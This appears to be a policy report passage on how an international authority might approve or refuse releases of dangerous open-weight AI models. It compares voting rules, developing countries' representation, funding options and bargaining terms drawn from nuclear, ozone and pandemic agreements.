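The Stimson Center considers help more promising when it also serves a country's own development. For AI, a donor could fund a national cybersecurity team that protects hospitals every day and occasionally sends takedown notices.

None of the precedents is a real test of a shared regional regulator. The regional coordinators under Resolution 1540 train and advise officials but cannot give orders. A shared AI office for West Africa or the Pacific could employ specialists whom no member could afford alone, but each member would still need a law making the office's decisions binding.

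Later start dates for poorer states are also largely untested, since neither weapons agreement gave those states more time. Extra time clearly helped with reporting under resolution 1540, where the number of reports rose from about 50 to 120 in the seven months after the deadline. It helped much less with chemical-weapons laws. A later date would protect a poor country from early penalties, but it would be most useful if donors paid for staff in the meantime. Until that date, hosting sites could also legally collect files there that were banned elsewhere.

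### The least a country without frontier developers would need to do

A workable regime would leave most of the enforcement to countries that have frontier developers or large hosting sites. Any other country would need a contact office, which could be a few officials in an existing cybersecurity agency. The office would receive notices from the authority and pass them to local hosting companies.

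The country would also need a short law requiring those companies to remove a banned model once notified. The law should refer to the authority's current list so that parliament would not have to vote on each addition, but the government should be able to object to an addition. Companies should be able to appeal. The authority's engineers should identify altered copies for governments that cannot do so themselves.

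The government would agree not to publish or host refused weights itself. It would not have to block websites, inspect what data-centre customers run or search anyone's computer. A clinic that had downloaded a model in good faith could keep using it.

If a government did not answer notices, the authority would first offer help. It would consider penalties only if the government had the means to act and refused. Where possible, it would aim those penalties at the hosting company. A country would take on fuller duties only if it gained a frontier developer or a large data-centre industry.

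## How developing countries could be represented in a release authority

A government that has to make local companies delete a banned model will want a say in which models the authority bans. Developing countries had almost no part in the early international agreements on AI. They now attend most of the large meetings, but those meetings produce no binding decisions. A release authority's decisions would be binding, so its voting rule would matter more to developing countries than an invitation to attend.

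### Who has been in the room

*Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, counted the countries in seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them, and 118, mostly in the global South, belonged to none. The choice of initiatives partly explains this result. One was a statement by G7 ministers, so only G7 members could have belonged to all seven. The count also left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the two General Assembly resolutions of 2024.

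The gap has since narrowed, though more in attendance than in rule-making. CADE counts 163 national delegations at the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, with over 60 ministers. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, while Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports 2,200 from over 100 countries. Some of these figures may count registrations rather than attendance. By any of these counts, many of the 118 must have attended.

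Few delegations can have spoken for long. The Dialogue's timetable set aside two hours for governments' high-level statements on the first morning, and the programme in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* added another 90 minutes. If all 163 delegations had used those slots, each would have had about 77 seconds. Countries can make better use of limited time by speaking as a bloc, as the G77 did through Uruguay. Delegates could also take part in the thematic discussions.

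Two UN agencies, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, led the Dialogue's secretariat. The organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. Developing countries got their main concern onto the agenda. EJIL: Talk! identifies access to AI technology as the recurring theme most likely to produce commitments, and finds very little in the statements about a forum for dealing with risks to peace and security.

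The UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI is the closest existing model for a release authority's technical body. The Secretary-General picked its members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The table groups the members by UN regional group, using the nationalities listed in IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The last column shows how many members each region would have if seats were allocated in proportion to the number of states.

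| UN regional group | Panel members | In proportion to states |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 11 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 11 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 7 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 5 |
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 6 |

Seventeen of the 40 members come from G77 countries other than China. China, the United States and Germany have two members each. The G77 is far better represented here than in the seven initiatives, but its share is still well below its share of UN membership, which is about two-thirds.

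The General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and 2 abstentions. The United States had asked for the vote and called the Panel a "significant overreach", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Panel is not allowed to recommend policy, so the US government would presumably object more strongly to a body that could stop an American company from publishing a model.

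### One application under five voting rules

Suppose a Chinese company applies to publish a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. China supports publication and the United States opposes it. Of about 130 other G77 members, 80 are in favour, 30 are against and 20 abstain. Of the remaining 62 states, including the United States, 12 are in favour, 45 are against and 5 abstain. The total is 93 in favour and 75 against, with 25 abstentions. These numbers are invented, but holding them fixed shows how much the outcome depends on the voting rule.

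**One state, one vote** is the system used in the UN General Assembly. Under a simple majority, the authority would approve the model by 93 to 75. Approval would fail under the Assembly's rule for important questions, which requires two-thirds of those voting, or 112 votes here. The G77 has no common position on release limits, but if it voted as a bloc it could approve almost anything, since its 130 votes are just over two-thirds of the UN's membership.

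The effect of a failed vote depends on the default rule. If a model stays closed unless members approve it, the Chinese company cannot publish after a failed vote. If the model is released unless members refuse it, opponents need 112 votes to block it. They have 75, so the model would be released even though no government had changed its opinion.

A release authority could have a board like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which makes most of the agency's decisions and has 35 members. In practice, thirteen seats go to the states most advanced in nuclear technology, including the leading one in each region. All the agency's members elect the other 22 by region. Most decisions need a simple majority, and no member has a veto.

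Suppose an AI board had China, 16 other G77 members and 18 members from elsewhere, with opinions divided as before. The board would vote 15 in favour and 17 against, with 3 abstentions, and so reject a model that the full membership had approved. If two of the four G77 opponents switched to voting in favour, the board would approve it by 17 to 15. A small developing country with a seat would have more influence than in a vote of all 193 members, but most would not have a seat in a given year. The G77's seats among the advanced states would probably go to India, Singapore or the United Arab Emirates rather than Nepal.

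Under the UN Security Council's voting rule, a decision needs nine of fifteen votes and fails if China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States votes against it. The United States could block approval of the Chinese model, and China could block its refusal. For an American model that the US government wanted published, China could block approval and the United States could block refusal. The outcome therefore depends on whether a model needs approval before release or can be released unless it is refused.

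Seven of the ten elected seats belong to Africa, the Asia-Pacific region and Latin America. A decision needs nine votes, and only eight would remain if all seven withheld theirs. Developing countries could also block a decision by acting together, but they could not pass one without other members' votes.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) allocates votes mostly by quota, which depends largely on the size of a country's economy. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes and China about 6%. The biggest decisions need 85%, so the United States can block them alone. The G77 members together hold well over 15%, so they can block them too if enough of them vote together. Ordinary decisions need only a simple majority, so rich countries, which hold a little more than half the votes, can pass them if they vote together.

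A release authority might instead weight votes by computing power. The United States has 75% of the capacity that the UN's panel counted, so it could decide any simple-majority vote alone. The countries outside the two supplier states have 10% between them, which would be too little to block even a decision that required 85% of the votes.

**A double majority.** The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, try to reach consensus on tightening its limits. If they fail, a change needs the support of two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. Until a 1990 amendment, the treaty instead required support from countries that used at least half of the chemicals, which favoured the biggest consumers.

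The Montreal Protocol treats China as a developing country. If a release authority did the same, the developing group would back the Chinese model by 81 to 30, and the other group would oppose it by 45 to 12. Neither approval nor refusal could pass, because each group would have a veto, although neither supplier state would have one.

| Rule | Vote to approve | Vote to refuse | Which supplier state could block alone |
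|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote, simple majority | Passes | Fails | Neither |
| One state, one vote, two-thirds | Fails | Fails | Neither |
| Board like the IAEA's | Fails | Passes | Neither |
| Security Council veto | Fails | Fails | Both |
| IMF votes, 85% majority | Fails | Probably fails | United States |
| Double majority | Fails | Fails | Neither |

In four of the six rows neither motion passes, so whether the model can be released depends on the default when members cannot agree. Developing countries that mainly want access should therefore argue at least as hard for release by default as for seats. Those more worried about attacks on their hospitals would want models withheld by default, because publication cannot be undone.

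Under any of these rules, a supplier state could still forbid its own company to publish a model that the authority had approved.

### What a delegate needs besides a vote

A delegate from Malawi might have a week to read a technical report on a model and decide how to vote. An American or British delegate could ask a government institute that had already tested the model. The Malawian delegate could ask a university, if the authority's rules allowed the report to be shared, or follow a larger country's lead. Many delegates in this position would follow a larger country, so an equal vote would give their own countries little influence.

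Secrecy makes it harder for developing countries to judge the evidence about a model. The most useful parts of a test report describe exactly how the model attacked something, and giving those details to 193 governments would be risky. Brookings notes that a US executive order of June 2026 also created a classified process for designating the most capable models. US officials might know something decisive about a model and be forbidden to tell Ghana's representative. The authority could require members to vote only on evidence that every voting member may read, but a supplier state would then have to share its evidence or lose the argument.

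Travel is a smaller problem. Delegates could attend ordinary meetings online, which would particularly suit Pacific states. But they might have to read secret test results in a guarded room, probably in Geneva or another expensive city.

Developing countries could share a seat on a release authority and split the cost of staffing it. Most IMF members already share an executive director, and some directors speak for more than a dozen countries. West African countries with a joint seat could employ three or four good specialists whom none of them could afford alone. But an IMF director has to cast all the group's votes the same way. Under that rule, if Nigeria and Ghana disagreed about a model, their director would have to cast one country's vote against its wishes.

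### Experts, regional testing and appeals

A panel of experts could assess what a model can do and leave states to decide whether the danger is acceptable. That would help delegates who have no testers of their own, provided they trusted the panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies depend on a fragile balance between governments' need for assessments that take account of political realities and scientists' need for freedom from political influence.

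Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the UN's AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assesses. Ukraine had earlier objected to the links between the panel's Russian expert and a state-owned bank. Drawing members from many regions doesn't prevent either problem. A release authority's experts should at least publish their funding sources and their disagreements. A dissenting opinion from one expert could be very useful to a small country that suspected the majority was wrong.

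Regional testing centres would give developing countries evidence of their own. Government testing institutes mostly measure danger, but the authority would also need to know what people would lose if it refused a model. A centre in Nairobi could measure how much better a new model was than existing ones at Swahili or Amharic, and whether the improvement would matter in a clinic. Brookings reports that specialists broadly agree on the need for independent evaluation beyond government safety institutes. In July a Chinese state research academy launched an initiative to pool evaluation work internationally.

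Every centre that held a copy of unpublished weights would be another place to steal them from, so the centres could instead run their tests remotely on the authority's machines. The centres would have real power if no refusal could take effect until one outside the supplier states had repeated the main test, but this rule would slow down urgent cases.

Appeals work much better against refusals than against approvals. If a company, or a government that wanted to use its model, won an appeal against a refusal months later, it would have lost little but time. An appeal against an approval is useless once the weights are published, so the authority would have to hold them back for a short period, perhaps 30 days, so that any member could object. Governments without technical staff would need free legal and scientific help to use that period. Appointments to the appeal body should not need unanimous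 agreement, a rule that let the United States block appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeal body until it stopped working in 2019.

### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China has built an intergovernmental organisation in which most members are developing countries. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members after eight more joined: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, 5 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 3 in Europe.

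Of the 37 WAICO members on SESEC's list, 29 are G77 members other than China. They include Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, Kenya and South Africa. Kenya and South Africa also signed the Norwegian and Finnish call. India, Nigeria and Singapore are not on the list. More than a third of the listed members are African, though some people in the Brookings discussion saw WAICO as mostly for show, with few African participants.

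WAICO has a Secretariat and a Council, which makes the decisions. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that the Council first seeks consensus and, if that fails, needs a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of all members make a quorum. With 38 members, the number given in EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), 26 would be a quorum and 18 of those could pass a decision, and China would have no formal veto.

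The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China ratified it first, in November 2026, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). Until many more members ratify, two or three governments could make decisions in the organisation's name. Magliveras points out that this would defeat the purpose of setting it up.

WAICO's functions include matching countries that need AI with suppliers, building capacity and coordinating technical standards. It cannot approve or refuse a model. Members are to encourage joint efforts to develop an "open-source ecosystem", but this does not oblige a Chinese company to publish anything. Members' contributions will follow the fee classes of the Universal Postal Union, which has a special class for the least developed countries. The Council may also accept money from companies, as long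 as this doesn't distort the organisation's aims.

China's influence in WAICO will come mostly from hosting the headquarters and supplying models that many members use. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China's bid to lead AI governance would lack traction without those models. A member that depended on Qwen might hesitate to vote against China on a technical standard, even if the treaty allowed it to. SESEC thinks it is still unclear whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to members adopting Chinese standards.

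The United States launched Pax Silica, a group it leads to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals, in December 2025. That was five months after Li proposed WAICO, so WAICO can't have begun as a response to Pax Silica, although IAPP's *A view from DC* suggests that it is one. The two do compete for members. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined Pax Silica in June 2026, and Kazakhstan belongs to both. According to Brookings, many Pax Silica members want reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models. Neither organisation has both supplier states as members, so neither could act as a release authority for the whole world.

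### Broad and slow, or narrow and ignored

Bodies that include many countries are slow to set up. World leaders agreed in September 2024 to create the Dialogue, and it first met almost 22 months later. In that time, open-weight models could catch up with the leading closed ones several times. If 193 governments had to negotiate over each application, a company might wait a year for a decision on a model that no longer stood out from others.

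A body with few members could decide within days, but it would have trouble getting other countries to help enforce its decisions. If a group that excluded Indonesia refused an application to release a model, Indonesia would have little reason to make its hosting companies delete it. India spent decades objecting to export controls that small groups had written. Other governments might obey out of fear of losing chips or API access, but they would probably look for ways around the rules.

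This worry has limits, because the United States and China could control most frontier releases between themselves. Since they might extend their deal on AI incidents to cover releases, developing countries have a reason to accept less than equal voting in a wider body.

A release authority could combine broad representation with quick decisions by adapting the IAEA's structure. All members could set the thresholds and criteria once a year by double majority, and a board of about 35 members could apply them to each model within a fixed time. The more precise the criteria, the less the board's membership would matter. Countries without a seat would still help write the rules, which is what Barbados asked for in September.

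The two supplier states, China and the United States, would probably demand vetoes before joining. Access would suffer least if a veto could block a refusal but not an approval. Each state could then shield its own companies' models from refusal, but could not keep the other's models from Kenya or Nepal. Protection against dangerous models would be much weaker, because the authority could refuse one only if the government of the company that made it agreed.

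## What terms might win developing countries' support

Supporters of a release authority could offer developing countries help, fair procedures and a say in decisions in return for accepting limits on the most dangerous open-weight models. Governments have struck similar bargains over nuclear technology, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and pandemic viruses. The ozone bargain worked best for poorer states, because rich countries had to pay for the changes they wanted. Donors are unlikely to be that generous over AI while they are cutting aid, but some of the terms that developing countries would value most would cost little.

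### Nuclear help in return for restraint

Under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states that gave up nuclear weapons kept an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. All parties promised to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, but they did not promise any particular sum. Much of the help comes through the technical cooperation programme of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which supports work such as cancer treatment and pest control.

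Contributions to this programme are voluntary. The agency's members set a target of €98 million for 2025 in the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Fund Allocation for 2025* (2024). They had paid 99.6% of it by the end of 2025, according to the Group of 77's *Statement of the G-77 and China* (2026). That is an average of about €650,000 for each of the roughly 150 countries that receive help. The programme depends heavily on a few large donors. In 2024, 111 of 177 member states paid their share in full, 16 paid part of it and 50 paid nothing, according to IAEA records. EU countries and the European Commission contributed more than €26 million in 2025, according to the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS.

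Poorer states are still dissatisfied, even though the fund almost met its target. In June 2026 the Group of 77 (G77) told the agency's board that the programme's resources were not "sufficient, assured and predictable", because more countries now need help and funding has not kept up. It also complained that some states delay or deny equipment and refuse visas to experts from developing countries. Inspections take about two-fifths of the agency's regular budget, though Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna (2026) objects that they take most of it. Iran has its own dispute with the inspectors, but the G77 also contrasts the money for cooperation with the money for the agency's other work.

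The G77 rejects any conditions on this help, including a requirement that a country first improve its nuclear security. Donors would probably meet the same objection if they offered computing time only to countries that deleted banned AI models. They could avoid that objection by making the aid a general duty under the agreement instead of a reward for each country's behaviour.

The nuclear powers also promised in Article VI of the treaty to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. More than half a century later they still have thousands of warheads, and many other states regard this as the treaty's main broken promise. India and Pakistan never joined the treaty.

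### Later deadlines and guaranteed costs for ozone

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that used little of the controlled chemicals ten extra years to meet its limits. India and China stayed out at first because they wanted money and technology as well as time. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra cost of switching to safer chemicals. They also wrote into the treaty that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on this help arriving, and China and India then joined.

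Rich countries have since contributed more than $4 billion to the fund, and the parties set its budget for 2024 to 2026 at $965 million. That is over $300 million a year, about three times what the nuclear programme's fund receives. Developing countries had until 2010, 14 years longer than rich countries, to stop using CFCs, the best-known of the chemicals. Nearly all met the deadline, apart from small exemptions for uses such as asthma inhalers.

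Disputes arose over which costs qualified and over privately owned technology. An Indian manufacturer, SRF, reportedly received a quote of about $25 million for the technology to make one substitute, and developed its own instead. But developing countries were satisfied enough to accept further limits in 2016, on the gases that had replaced CFCs. India and Pakistan are in the group with the latest deadlines for those gases.

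### Virus samples in return for vaccines

In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with the World Health Organization (WHO) after a foreign company used an Indonesian virus to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not have been able to afford. WHO members settled the dispute in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, countries share flu viruses, and companies that use WHO's laboratory network together pay $28 million a year, about half the network's running costs. Vaccine makers also sign contracts that together reserve roughly a tenth of future pandemic vaccine production for WHO.

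The companies have mostly paid, but nobody knows whether they and their governments would honour the vaccine contracts when supplies were short, because the contracts apply only in a flu pandemic and the last one was in 2009. COVID-19 gave poorer states reason to doubt that they would. COVAX, the scheme for sharing COVID vaccines, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses in 2021 and delivered less than half of that.

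Governments adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it does not yet bind anyone because countries cannot sign it until they agree an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits from them. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would offer WHO a target of 20% of their vaccines, tests and treatments in a pandemic, at least half of that free.

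Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026. In September they still disagreed about which pathogens the annex should cover, which laboratories and databases would take part, and who would oversee the system (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). Some delegations thought the stakes were too high to rush. In November, a French diplomat who had co-chaired the negotiations on the main agreement joined the leadership of the annex talks (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*), but that month's talks ended without a final text. Governments now aim to finish by May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

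The timing of benefits matters in all three cases. Non-nuclear states accepted binding limits in return for voluntary help, and half a century later they are still asking for more. Developing countries demanded and got a fund before most of the ozone limits applied to them. Governments left the hardest part of the Pandemic Agreement's exchange until last, and the whole agreement is on hold until they settle it. An AI agreement should therefore settle its limits and benefits at the same time.

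### Where the comparison with AI fails

Model weights are much easier to copy than anything the nuclear and ozone agreements control. Inspectors can count fuel rods, and a CFC factory is hard to move. Giving poorer countries a later deadline to phase out CFCs did limited harm to the ozone layer, but a website in one exempt country could distribute a banned model to the whole world. Mistakes are also harder to correct. When scientists traced a rise in emissions of one CFC partly to eastern China, the Chinese authorities cracked down and emissions fell again, but no government could reverse the spread of a leaked model this way.

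Approved models are one benefit that costs almost nothing to share with developing countries such as Nepal, because they are easy to copy. A vaccine maker, by contrast, has to produce every dose it donates.

Private companies own the leading models, so a government cannot simply promise them to others. Vaccine makers signed contracts with WHO because they needed virus samples. AI companies need less from most poor countries, though they do want text and speech in languages that are scarce online. A group of countries could license this data only to developers that publish the resulting weights, but a company might decide that supporting the language was not worth releasing its weights. Poorer states could also refuse to help remove banned files, which is probably their strongest source of leverage.

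Supplier states also have reasons to hold back. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) predicts that security agencies will press for an end to releases as open-weight models become more dangerous, and doubts that countries controlling frontier AI will have much incentive to share it. Many developing countries do not see the danger as urgent. A workshop summary by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance reports that promises about catastrophic risk do not resonate in much of the world, where lost jobs are a more familiar worry. These countries would expect compensation for limits they see as mainly protecting others.

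### Eight possible terms

| Term | Objection it answers | Who would pay | Why they might refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed free zone | Limits will spread to the models countries already use | Nobody in cash, but everyone would bear the risk of a dangerous small model | Supplier states may want to restrict small models as they improve |
| Approval if the authority misses its deadline | Delay is a form of gatekeeping | Member states, for enough testers | An overloaded authority could let a dangerous model out for good |
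| Published reasons | A few countries define the danger in private | Supplier states, in lost secrecy | Reasons could reveal attack methods or intelligence |
| Refusals that expire | A temporary lead becomes permanent | The authority, for new tests | Some dangers do not fade |
| The same tests for closed models | The leaders keep what they deny to others | Companies that sell closed models | They could lose sales, and the US government rejects global governance of AI |
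| Computing time | Poor countries remain mere consumers | Cloud companies or donors | Paying customers want the same chips |
| Money for local testing and language data | Foreign testers decide everything | Donors, or developers through fees | Donors are cutting aid, and free models earn little |
| Early access for defenders | The weakest systems are repaired last | Developers | Accounts could leak, or their own government could forbid it |

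The free zone would cover everything already published, ordinary adaptations of approved models, and new models below the threshold that pass a simple check for dangerous skills. Members could narrow it only if a majority of developing countries agreed.

The authority might have 60 days to decide, with one 30-day extension if it explained why. If it still had not decided, the developer could publish the model. The authority could also limit how many models each company had under review at once, to keep any company from overloading the testers with applications.

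Every refusal would include the kind of danger, the test used, the model's score and the acceptable score, but not the steps of any attack. The US government gave Anthropic less detail than this in June 2026.

A refusal could lapse after a year unless new tests showed that the danger remained. The time limit suits the risk of cyberattacks, because software makers can fix many of the flaws in the meantime. It suits the risk of biological weapons less well, and the authority might have to renew those refusals for many years. But the countries that wanted a renewal would have to produce evidence each time.

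The authority would judge every model by how much dangerous help the public could get from it. Open and closed models could still get different results, because a hosted model keeps its filters and a downloaded one does not. If a closed model's filters were easy to get around, the company would have to stop selling access until it had fixed them. This would still let a government use a dangerous model privately, so it would answer only part of the complaint about double standards. Going further would mean limiting military use, which the supplier states would almost certainly reject.

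The computing time needed to adapt a model is relatively inexpensive. AI Singapore's longest training step for SEA-LION used 32 chips for just under eight days. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost about $12,000, so $1 million would pay for around 80 such runs. Staff, failed attempts and collecting the text would cost much more. A cloud company might donate the computing time to win customers, but users should then be free to move their finished models elsewhere.

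Early access to new models would give security teams in developing countries time to find and repair flaws before attackers could use those models. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey note that the US order of June 2026 interrupted Anthropic's early-access scheme, Project Glasswing, just after it had opened to Europe. A promise of access to Ghana would be no more secure. Many countries also lack people to use the access, and the South Centre argues that access without the ability to use AI "does not amount to inclusion". It might work better if the developer scanned a country's public systems and donors paid local engineers to install the repairs, though some governments would refuse to let a foreign company read their code.

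### How much money is realistic

The UN Secretary-General's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sets out the most detailed plan for helping poorer countries with AI. It proposes a Global Fund for AI, initially of $1 billion to $3 billion, which would aim to give the countries with the least AI capacity a minimum of skills, computing, data and models within two to four years. In February 2026 António Guterres set the target at $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (Global Issues, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits all*, 2026).

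If the fund shared $3 billion equally among the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable, each would get about $33 million. That could pay for a small national AI centre but not for frontier development, since Abecassis and colleagues project that a single leading training run will cost $2.8 billion in 2027.

There is little sign of the money so far. The UN's progress page, *Objective 5.9*, lists the first milestone as completed because the Secretary-General submitted his report. In July 2026 the G77 and China were still asking for the financing options to be put into operation and for finance to become an "integral component" of AI governance. The Democratic Republic of the Congo backed the proposed fund at the UN in September, according to Jahangir and Hendrix, but the country would be a recipient. The network that some states have formed to exchange help with AI skills, reported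 by the South Asian Herald, is useful but is not a fund.

Larger sums have been announced, including a $60 billion fund that a 2025 summit on AI in Africa resolved to create. According to the United Nations report, several such announcements do not identify a source of funding. Even if the African fund covered all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing.

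The UN wants its AI fund to copy features of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which pays out as countries meet agreed targets. By February 2026, the Global Fund had pledges of $11.85 billion against a fundraising target of $18 billion, and nine of its ten leading donors had cut their pledges, according to Human Rights Watch's *Donor nation cuts to global health financing affect millions* (2026). The United States reduced its pledge from $6 billion to $4.6 billion, according to Health Policy Watch's *Global Fund Raises $11.4 Billion, Including $4.6 Billion From United States* (2025). The Global Fund had this trouble even though it estimates that it has saved 70 million lives, so an AI fund with no record would probably find it harder to raise money.

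The UN could hardly fill the gap itself. Guterres warned in January 2026 that the organization risked "imminent financial collapse" (Franczak and Abrar, 2026, *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process*).

The UN report also suggests that technology platforms donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of their transactions. Raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower. The report cites a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, but governments made airlines collect that charge, while platforms could stop donating at any time. The report's other options include bonds backed by donors' future payments and debt cancellation for countries that invest in AI, both of which require a government to give up money.

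A release authority could raise a smaller sum more reliably through fees, as WHO does with companies that use its flu network. Four regional testing centres at $5 million a year each, plus $10 million for language data, would total $30 million, close to what the flu companies pay. The centres' costs are a guess, but the comparison suggests that a useful programme could start without a billion-dollar fund. The authority should base the fees on revenue and charge closed-model companies too. Otherwise, companies that give their weights away would fund the whole programme. OpenAI and Anthropic might refuse to finance a body that could restrict their products, unless their governments required it.

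Negotiators could draw on the ozone agreement for a way to hold donors to their pledges. If contributions fell below, say, 80% of the agreed amount, developing countries could suspend their duty to make hosting companies remove banned models. Donors would dislike this clause, and using it would make dangerous models easier to find, but it would give developing countries more leverage than another statement of concern.

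### What Pakistan, India and Nigeria could accept

These governments have not commented on such terms, so their likely reactions have to come from short speeches.

Pakistan would probably be the easiest to persuade, because it is open to slowing frontier AI and objects mainly to gatekeeping. Deadlines for decisions, published reasons and refusals that expire would limit a gatekeeper's discretion. If the terms also included equal testing of closed models and a vote on the criteria, Pakistan could accept refusals without contradicting its position. Money would help, but it would not address Pakistan's objection without these limits.

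India would probably stay out of an agreement that didn't treat countries equally, however much computing time others offered. It refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which sets different rules for different states, but accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons for all members. It might therefore agree to tests for a short list of dangers if American and Chinese closed models faced them too. India also defends its right to its own models, so the agreement would have to let an Indian company keep using a model within India, under safeguards, after it had been refused release. Jahangir and Hendrix record that India's foreign minister promised to make AI part of its partnerships with the global South, so India might even prefer to donate computing time rather than receive it.

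Nigeria objects to restrictions based on fear. It could most easily accept a rule that allows models to be released by default and requires the authority to show a specific danger before refusing one. The free zone and the deadline would support that rule. Computing time and data for Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo would give the government a visible benefit from agreeing. Help for cyber defenders would also appeal to Nigeria, where a cyberattack disrupted ports in 2025.

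India, Pakistan and Nigeria could probably all accept the free zone, tests for specific dangers, release by default, deadlines, published reasons, refusals that expire and equal treatment of closed models. Most of these terms require little beyond testers, so shrinking aid budgets would not rule them out. Getting the United States to agree would be harder, because its companies sell the leading closed models. If it refused equal treatment, the authority might still win over Pakistan and Nigeria with the other terms, but it would probably lose India. If the authority also kept models closed by default, Nigeria would have little reason to stay.
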